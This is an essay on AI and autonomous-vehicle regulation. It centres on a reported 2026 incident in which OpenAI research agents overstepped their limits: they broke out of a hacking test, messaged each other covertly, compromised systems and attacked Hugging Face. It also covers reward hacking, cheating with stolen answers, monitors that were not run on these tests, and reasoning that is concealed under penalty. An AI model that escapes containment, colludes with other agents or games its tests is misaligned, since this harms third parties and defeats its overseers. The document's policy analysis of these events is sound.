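Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know whose. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) includes a dated list of the warnings, compiled from OpenAI's disclosures, and most of this table relies on that list. An agent here is a copy of a model working through a task on its own.

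| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. It shuts nothing down. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Researchers trace it to agents exchanging messages, and staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5–7 July | Another alert reveals that agents have compromised an internal system. OpenAI makes partial repairs and resumes the tests. |
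| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19–20 July | A further alert prompts an investigation, and OpenAI connects its agents to the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models, then stops training, and on the last day finds one more copy still running. |

OpenAI went public about a day after it made the connection, but eight weeks after a team first saw something wrong. It says the people handling the 5 July alert did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Nguyen and colleagues are more critical, pointing out that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that staff who knew of the activity let the test continue. In June, it was much easier to see that agents meant to work alone were not doing so than to foresee an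 attack on another company.

Most of this record comes from OpenAI, though two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety group, carried out an outside review. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that they spent six days at OpenAI and covered events from 26 June to 13 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the May sighting. The review also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of the company's own investigation.

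Other outsiders could only ask OpenAI for information. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that three days after the disclosure, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. In ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked for details of the attack and for $100 million worth of computing to build defences. OpenAI published its report a month later, fairly quickly for a company investigating itself, but it chose both the date and the contents.

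One detail of Hugging Face's response is evidence against stricter guardrails. When the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim studying malicious code from an attacker writing it. Hugging Face had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines instead. The AI companies chose to use those filters, but a law requiring them would have caused the same problem unless it exempted defenders.

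### Why California's law did not require a report

Hugging Face and OpenAI are American companies, and OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so the law most likely to apply was California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under its main provisions, as summarised by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework that sets out how it judges and limits catastrophic risks, secures its models and responds to incidents. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model.

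The law's reporting duty covers "critical safety incidents". A developer has 15 days from discovery to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
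3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The third kind, "loss of control", is the natural description of what happened in July, but it requires a death or an injury, as does the first, and there was none. The second covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without human oversight, which fits the breach well, but the damage was far below the required $1 billion. The remaining kind is deception, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through its elements and find each open to argument.

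The first element is deception of the developer. The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which sounds deceptive, but they may just have been using every available means to finish the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the models had tried to hide their actions.

The law's exception for tests is disputed. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability on a set task, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better. If every incident during a test were exempt, the law would not cover much of what goes wrong before release.

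Materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to establish. OpenAI later called the breach a "warning shot", which supports the case for reporting it. But almost any gain in a model's abilities raises the risk of catastrophe a little, and this incident caused limited financial loss and no injuries.

A developer has to report only if all three elements are present. If a lawyer thinks each has a 60% chance of being met and treats them as independent, the chance of a duty to report is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Arnold and Llerena add that a company often cannot tell whether the elements are present without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials also thought the breach did not meet the threshold.

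The public would not have learned much from a reportable breach either. The report goes to a state office, and the law requires little more than a date and a short description. Developers must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could have given better warning, but a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty rewards companies for assessing less, unless the law also sets a minimum for what they must assess.

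Amendments to the bill added the requirement of actual harm. The California State Assembly's analysis lists changes that limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed assessments of internal models from public view. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* sums up one result as "no harm, no need to report". KQED attributes the softening of the bill to industry pressure.

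Defenders of deregulation can fairly point out that the state had a binding law and that it failed to cover the event. But the provision that failed follows their own principle of waiting for harm. Under that provision, officials learn of a dangerous event only after it has hurt someone, by which time they would probably have heard of it anyway.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of an incident. New York allows 72 hours instead of 15 days, but neither deadline applies to an event outside the definition. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This similarity limits the cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws, but it also means that all three leave out the same events. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect California's choices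 in implementing its law to have effects well beyond the state.

The same gap left other incidents outside SB 53. Mission Local lists intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's systems and the hijacking of a German website by OpenAI agents in May. Governor Gavin Newsom's office replied that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is a reasonable defence of a first attempt if the legislature does update the law. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency adjust the definition by regulation and have companies report unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt.

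### Would the abandoned rules have brought earlier disclosure?

In 2024 the California legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, also by State Senator Scott Wiener, but Newsom vetoed it. Its final text would have required developers to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Critical harms included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The increase in risk could come from a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, or from a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

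How much sooner a report would have arrived depends on when OpenAI knew enough about the event. The table gives the latest date for a report under each law, assuming the event was reportable.

| If the clock started on | SB 53 (15 days) | SB 1047 (72 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, the first sighting | 10 June | 29 May |
| 5 July, the compromise of an internal system | 20 July | 8 July |
| 20 July, the link to Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |

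OpenAI told the public on 21 July. If the reporting period began only when the company connected its agents to the attack, this voluntary disclosure came before the deadlines in both SB 1047 and SB 53. Under SB 1047, the 5 July alert is the more plausible starting point, because by then agents had done something nobody requested and a technical control had failed. OpenAI would then have had to report to the attorney general by 8 July, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. Under SB 53's deadline, the report could have come a week after the break-in ended.

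Under SB 1047, the state would therefore probably have received a report earlier. It is much less likely that the state could have used it, because two days is very little time for a government office to understand a technical notice and persuade a company to stop. The deadline might have helped more inside OpenAI. Someone senior would have had to decide that week whether agents breaking into an internal system counted as a safety incident, and would have had a reason to find out what other teams had seen in May. Until 10 July, a company lawyer could still have argued successfully that the risk of a critical harm had not "demonstrably" increased.

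The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down fully and promptly, but OpenAI found a copy still running nine days after it identified the model responsible. The bill required yearly outside audits too, which SB 53 does not. An auditor comparing OpenAI's monitoring promises with its practice might have noticed that the monitors did not run on these tests.

Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill applied only to the most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". The model mainly responsible for the breach was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's largest, so a law limited to expensive models would very likely have covered it. But one incident at a rich company provides little evidence about the other effects that the bill's opponents feared, such as those on developers who release open-weight models.

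President Biden's revoked executive order would have helped less, because it did not require companies to report incidents when they happened. Under the quarterly schedule that the Commerce Department proposed, news of the July events would have been due after the end of September, more than two months after OpenAI's announcement, so the repeal almost certainly did not delay disclosure of the breach. A report for April to June could have mentioned the sighting in May, but only if the people writing the report had known about the sighting and thought it important. The test results that the order required might have given officials a better idea of how well OpenAI's models could hack.

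### Investigations and lawsuits

Defenders of deregulation expect existing law to deal with cases like this one, and officials have tried to use it. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and several individual states had opened inquiries by November. The FTC's involvement supports the argument that an agency with a general mandate can act on AI without a new statute, but none of the inquiries had yet established who, if anyone, must pay.

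California went furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

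The figure of 80 is hard to interpret because it could cover anything from an agent that briefly reached a website to another attack on the scale of July's, and nobody has published the number of tests in which these episodes occurred. The state blames OpenAI for this uncertainty, alleging that the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. The two sides also differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. According to the complaint, the company claims to have realised only after Hugging Face informed it. In its published account, OpenAI says that its monitoring detected the attack and that it notified Hugging Face.

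OpenAI told CNBC that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major lab has encountered. It added that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint about being singled out has some merit, because a company that discloses more gives prosecutors more evidence, and a rival that kept quiet about a similar escape would face no suit. A reporting duty for every large developer would remove most of this disadvantage.

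Bonta is relying on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, both far older than modern AI. This supports the defenders' claim that general laws can reach new technology. But the penalties could be small. Smalley puts them at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, though a court could count violations differently and arrive at much more. The state also wants repayment of victims' losses and an order to stop the practices, and the order would threaten a company of OpenAI's size more than the payments would.

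Florida's suit against OpenAI, sometimes mentioned alongside California's, predates the breach. Attorney General James Uthmeier sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over a product that he said they knew could harm consumers. Florida has since joined the states looking into the breach.

Lawsuits also shape how people describe the event. Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned" because those words draw attention to the software and away from the managers who resumed the tests. They see a series of conventional safety failures, for which companies have always been answerable. They add that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. They are right that a court can ask why tests continued after an alert without a theory of machine behaviour. But it still matters why the models attacked another company,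 because the answer affects which rules would help.

### Did missing rules cause the misalignment, or hide it?

Critics of deregulation often conflate two claims. The first is that a lack of rules causes misalignment, and the second is that it leaves misaligned behaviour undetected, uncontained or unreported. The breach is weak evidence for the first claim but fairly strong evidence for the second.

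Misalignment of this kind arises in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If cheating earns the score, training strengthens cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. When OpenAI reviewed the records of one of the model's training runs, it found that as training went on, the model tried more often to find hidden files and probe the limits of the test system. Agents also sent each other more unauthorised messages, a habit that OpenAI believes grew out of other training in which it had deliberately taught agents to work together.

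The hacking test then brought out these habits. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (about 22%), and some of those may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Agents that had no honest way to succeed and no training in when to give up kept looking for another way. Some agents doubted in their written reasoning that they had permission, and a few refused to take part. Others dropped their doubts after another agent wrote that they could go ahead.

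None of these causes depends on the law, so a company in a strictly regulated country would run into the same problem if it used the same training method. The evidence also extends beyond OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed intrusions of their own. Researchers recorded reward hacking in simple game-playing programs a decade ago, long before the debate over SB 1047. A lack of rules could still make the problem worse if competition led a company to train on tasks it knew were broken. California alleges that OpenAI's culture put speed first, but it has not yet proved this or shown that it caused the models' behaviour.

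OpenAI already had software that scanned its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the breach. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding its public ChatGPT product could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test.

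These results may overstate what OpenAI's monitors would have caught in July, because the company improved them after the incident, knowing what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the people who received the June alert decided that the test could continue. A legal duty to monitor would probably have shortened the incident, and might have prevented it, but only if the law also required someone to stop a test after a serious alert.

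A monitoring rule could reduce misalignment as well as expose it, because a developer that catches cheating during training can stop rewarding it, and the finished model will have learned less of it. But OpenAI researchers found in earlier work that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat. A sensible rule would therefore require companies to monitor for misbehaviour but let them decide how to train it away.

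A badly drafted rule could do harm by banning tests without filters. OpenAI turned off its filters because a model that refuses to hack will score badly on a hacking test, however capable it is. Under such a ban, companies and governments would underestimate what the models can do. Isolation and monitoring do not distort the results in this way.

### What OpenAI changed, and the law it asked for

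OpenAI made large changes without any legal order. It locked away the model mainly responsible for the breach. It now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all training and testing where the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company also began rewarding models in training for recognising when a task is impossible and stopping.

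OpenAI also paused some work. In August it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold late that month. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, and described this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. The new controls had evidently not blocked every route to the internet, but the company did stop work this time, which it had not done in May or June.

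These pauses also give some idea of the burden a rule would impose. OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" from isolating and monitoring its tests after the fact, in a hurry, but gave no figure. Building the same safeguards from the start would presumably be less of a burden, but it would still take engineers and computing power away from other work.

In August OpenAI asked California to write some of this into law. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed SB 53 the year before. It now wanted the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while companies train and test new models, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Such a rule would have applied directly to the tests that led to the breach.

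In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Darren Kimura, a technology executive, said large companies can absorb the cost of such safeguards but their competitors may not be able to, so the request could protect OpenAI's lead. This is the defenders' argument about entrenchment, and OpenAI does have an interest in making rivals pay for what it has already built. But SB 53's framework duty applies to large developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. If the new duties kept that threshold, they would burden OpenAI's main rivals and spare most start-ups. A company just above the threshold could still be at a disadvantage, because it would need much the same engineering as OpenAI and have far less money to pay for it.

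### Promises under competition

Until a legislature passes such a rule, much depends on what the companies promise in their safety frameworks. The strongest promise was to pause, and Anthropic's original 2023 framework committed the company to stop training more powerful models if their dangerous capabilities outran its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

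Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stops while its competitors carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The argument has some force, because a pause by one of several labs delays that lab's models but hardly delays equally capable models elsewhere, and the lab loses influence over how the field develops. The argument also supports a binding rule that would make every developer stop at once.

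According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that not only Anthropic but also OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause at certain red lines. The institute is a nonprofit critic of the industry that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and "weakened" could mean a small change or a large one, but all four companies moved in the same direction.

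Some labs have written into their safety frameworks the conditions under which they may weaken them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. An earlier version of Anthropic's framework had a similar clause because the company reasoned that its own models would add little risk if a competitor's were already causing it.

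Such a clause is easy to defend for one company and one rival, but when several companies have one, each can use the others' cuts to justify its own. If one lab cuts its testing from eight weeks to four, a second can cite the first and cut to five, which is still more careful than the first. The first may then see little reason to go back to eight, and a third can cite both. Each lab also judges its rivals with little knowledge of their actual safeguards. The conditions in OpenAI's framework would slow this process, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

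OpenAI's pauses are evidence that competition does not always prevent a lab from holding back. The company stopped important work twice in two months while its rivals kept going. But it did so after a public embarrassment, with several governments investigating, and the second pause lasted less than two weeks. No company has yet publicly faced the harder test of whether it would hold back for six months because of a danger that only its own staff had seen.

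SB 53 gives these promises some legal force. Monitor Daily's *Who's Monitoring the Monster?* explains that a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per incident. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes and explains any material change within 30 days. A developer that has promised to pause can therefore comply by deleting the promise and publishing an explanation. The law may even discourage ambitious promises, since each one exposes the company to penalties if it fails to follow through. Anthropic dropped its commitment within two months of SB 53 taking effect, though it gave competition as its reason and there is no sign that the penalty influenced it.

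Without a pause commitment, outsiders need another way to judge whether a company is being careful enough. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and in October 2026 METR reviewed its claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. It also thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had kept out of the public version.

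The review supports the case for voluntary oversight, because Anthropic let a critic see material that the public could not, and the critic published an unflattering verdict. Yet limited capability becomes less reassuring with every new model, and a company can respond to such a verdict however it likes. Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent audit, while California's law does not.

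## Self-driving cars in Arizona and California

Self-driving cars allow a better comparison of rules than frontier models do. Arizona and California are neighbours that regulated the same technology differently at the same time, and some companies operated in both. The comparison is still imperfect, because companies chose where to test and San Francisco is harder to drive in than suburban Phoenix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described both sets of rules in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It warned that no comprehensive study had tested whether state rules on self-driving cars work.

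### An invitation and a permit

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, opened the state's roads to self-driving cars by executive order in August 2015. The order's only condition on how a car operated was that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, should direct it if necessary. Companies did not have to apply for permission or describe a safety plan. A second order, on 1 March 2018, required companies testing empty cars to send a written statement confirming, among other things, that the cars could stop safely if the system failed. The state had no process for checking these statements, and companies that kept a person in the car did not have to send one.

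California adopted its first testing rules in September 2014. A company needed a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with an operator in the car. It had to train its operators, test the system in controlled conditions beforehand and report crashes. It also had to report each year how often the system disengaged, meaning that a human took over or the system gave up control. Testing without an operator required a second kind of permit, and opening a service to the public required a third. By January 2019 the DMV had issued 62 permits of the first kind, one of the second and none of the third.

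The disengagement reports may have done some harm, because a company can lower its count by letting the system keep driving in situations where a more careful company would hand control to the operator.

In December 2016, Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without a permit, which would have cost $150. It argued that cars needing constant human supervision were not autonomous under state law. The DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week. Uber sent the cars to Arizona, where Ducey welcomed them and accused California of "more bureaucracy and more regulation". Uber later applied for a California permit and received one in March 2017, although people often tell the story as if the company had escaped regulation for good. It then tested in both states, with most of its cars in Arizona, which had fewer requirements.

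### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph with an operator behind the wheel.

Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. A car travelling at 45 mph needs roughly 95 feet to stop at the strongest braking Uber's software allowed. But the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it changed the label it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

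The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that could prevent the crash. Otherwise, Uber relied on the operator to intervene. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, because the Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that the factory-fitted system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

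The operator was watching a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". In autumn 2017 the company had cut the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB found that two other factors contributed to the crash. Herzberg, who had taken methamphetamine, crossed in front of an approaching car, and Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee testing.

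Liability law brought the family a settlement with Uber within two weeks but gave the public little information. Uber did not disclose the terms. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Most of what outsiders know about Uber's safety practices comes from the federal investigation, which took 20 months. Federal law bars anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages.

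### Would a permit have prevented it?

The board thought a better approval process would have made testing safer. It recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review the plan before testing began. Under that rule, Uber would have had to explain how one person could stay alert on a route its cars had driven about 50,000 times, and a reviewer could have asked who was watching the camera recordings.

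California's actual permit might not have helped. It required a trained operator to actively monitor the car. Uber's operator had completed training that included written and driving tests, and company rules banned phones while the car was moving. Uber already held a California permit at the time of the crash, so the state's process had not stopped it from testing or led it to fix its oversight elsewhere. The case therefore supports the board's proposed rule more than the one California had.

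After the crash, Pennsylvania came closer to a rule that might have prevented it. Its July 2018 guidance recommended two operators above 25 mph, or one with enhanced training, and a second person watching the road in Tempe might well have been enough. But officials told the investigators that the crash had strongly influenced the guidance, and it is easier to write the right rule after an accident has shown what went wrong.

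Pennsylvania's permit was also voluntary, yet all six companies testing there had one because they valued the state's approval. The state had sent every application back for more information before approving it, which suggests that the review found gaps. The federal voluntary scheme did less well. By November 2019, only 16 developers had sent a safety self-assessment to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, and the agency did not evaluate the assessments.

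The precautions that Uber adopted later suggest roughly how much a good rule would have burdened the company. Uber stopped testing for nine months, then returned with two people in each car, a camera that sounded an alert when the driver looked away, a speed limit of 25 mph and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also changed its software. When Uber simulated the crash with a newer version, the car braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. If a rule had required a second operator and a working camera alert in 2017, Uber would have had to spend more on wages and run fewer cars, but it could have kept testing on public roads.

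Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, showing that a state can act quickly without a permit system. But when the board finished its report, other companies could still test cars in Arizona with an operator, as Uber had.

### What Cruise left out

By August 2023 California had allowed Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, owned mainly by General Motors, to carry paying passengers around San Francisco at any hour in cars without a driver. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began its standard response of pulling over, which dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

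Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said the company showed video only up to the first stop, and that officials learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the recording to regulators, but poor internet connections interfered at some meetings. It also found that staff had not told regulators aloud what happened after the stop. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

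The DMV received the complete video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because it considered the cars unsafe and said the company had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service in every state. Regulators and prosecutors later imposed penalties, the largest being $1.5 million for incomplete federal crash reports. Cruise was spending billions of dollars, so losing its permits threatened it far more than the fines did. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

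California's permit process had not revealed the fault before the crash. A test would have caught it only if someone had thought to simulate a person trapped under the car after a collision with another vehicle. The permit system worked better after the crash, because officials could stop the service without proving a case in court. But for more than a week they relied on an incomplete account from the company that had the most to lose, much as outsiders later relied on OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach. Requiring companies to hand over all sensor data and video within a day of a serious injury would have been an easy way to get officials the full record sooner.

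### Waymo's safety record

The best evidence for allowing driverless cars comes from Waymo. The company reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Waymo publishes the data and explains how it makes the comparison.

1. It counts every crash in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault, and divides the total by the miles driven.
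2. It calculates a human crash rate from police records and traffic data for the same areas. This covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets and leaves out freeways.
3. It raises the human rate, because NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes.

The results below are injury crashes per million miles.

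| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area, California | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles, California | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin, Texas | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta, Georgia | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

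Waymo's employees did this analysis, and the company has an interest in the result. But the methods come from papers in a peer-reviewed journal, the latest covering 56.7 million miles, and other researchers can repeat the calculation. The crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires from every operator of driverless cars, so the defenders' best evidence for deployment depends partly on a federal disclosure rule.

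The result also holds under two rough checks. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate is still 74% lower. San Francisco accounts for well over half of the crashes avoided, because its human rate is so high. If that rate were as low as Los Angeles's, the overall reduction would be about 73%.

Other limits are harder to quantify. The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so the figures do not show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new one. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, and none of these cities gets much snow. To match police data, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, so it would not count a pile-up that its car provoked without being hit. The data on deaths are also limited. American drivers have recently averaged a little over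 one death per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles would normally involve only about three.

Waymo's safety record does not consistently improve or worsen with the strictness of state rules. Its rate in Phoenix is lower than in either Californian area, but compared with local drivers, it does better in Phoenix than in Los Angeles and worse than in San Francisco. This is good evidence that a careful company can operate safely under Arizona's lighter rules, but weaker evidence that strict rules are unnecessary, because Waymo develops one driving system for all its cities and may build it to satisfy California. The table also covers only Waymo, the company that has lasted longest, while Uber and Cruise had their worst failures under the same two states' rules.

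### The freeway ban and the recalls

Waymo's crash figures do not include the incidents in 2026 in which its cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes without hitting anyone. The company paused freeway rides in May after several cars entered construction zones. In June it recalled almost 4,000 vehicles (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). By late July it had begun to return to freeways (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

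After the fix, Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco, and another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. The DMV found that repeated intrusions into places where people were working posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). To return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026).

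Waymo then stopped all its freeway rides in the US. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A California order thus led to a change in Arizona, Florida and Texas, as Cruise's suspension had three years earlier. Riders in those states lost freeway service, but the change also gave construction workers there protection that their own states had not required.

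On 19 November Waymo filed two federal recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy so far was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer and then lost sight of them. Waymo had already finished the software update for this problem on 6 November.

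Recalls under general car-safety law apply to driverless cars in every state, which supports the argument that existing law can handle new technology. But the June recall did not fix the problem, and NHTSA is now examining whether another recall fixed the one it addressed. In November, the agency opened an inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed a fix.

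California's DMV acted before anyone was hurt. Most of SB 53's reporting duty depends on actual harm, but the DMV needed only to find a hazard, and eleven near misses in six weeks gave it good reason to find one. Its power to impose conditions on an existing permit was more useful here than its initial approval of the service, because that approval had not revealed the problem with closed lanes.

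No one has published an estimate of how much harm the ban does. Riders can still take Waymo on ordinary streets, so they mainly lose time. Some will drive themselves on the freeway instead, and Waymo's published comparison doesn't show whether that makes them less safe.

### Tesla in Texas

Texas went further than Arizona. A 2017 state law barred cities from regulating self-driving cars and let companies carry passengers without a permit if the cars had insurance, recorded data and could obey traffic laws. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In California, where Tesla did not have a driverless permit, its ride service used human drivers that year.

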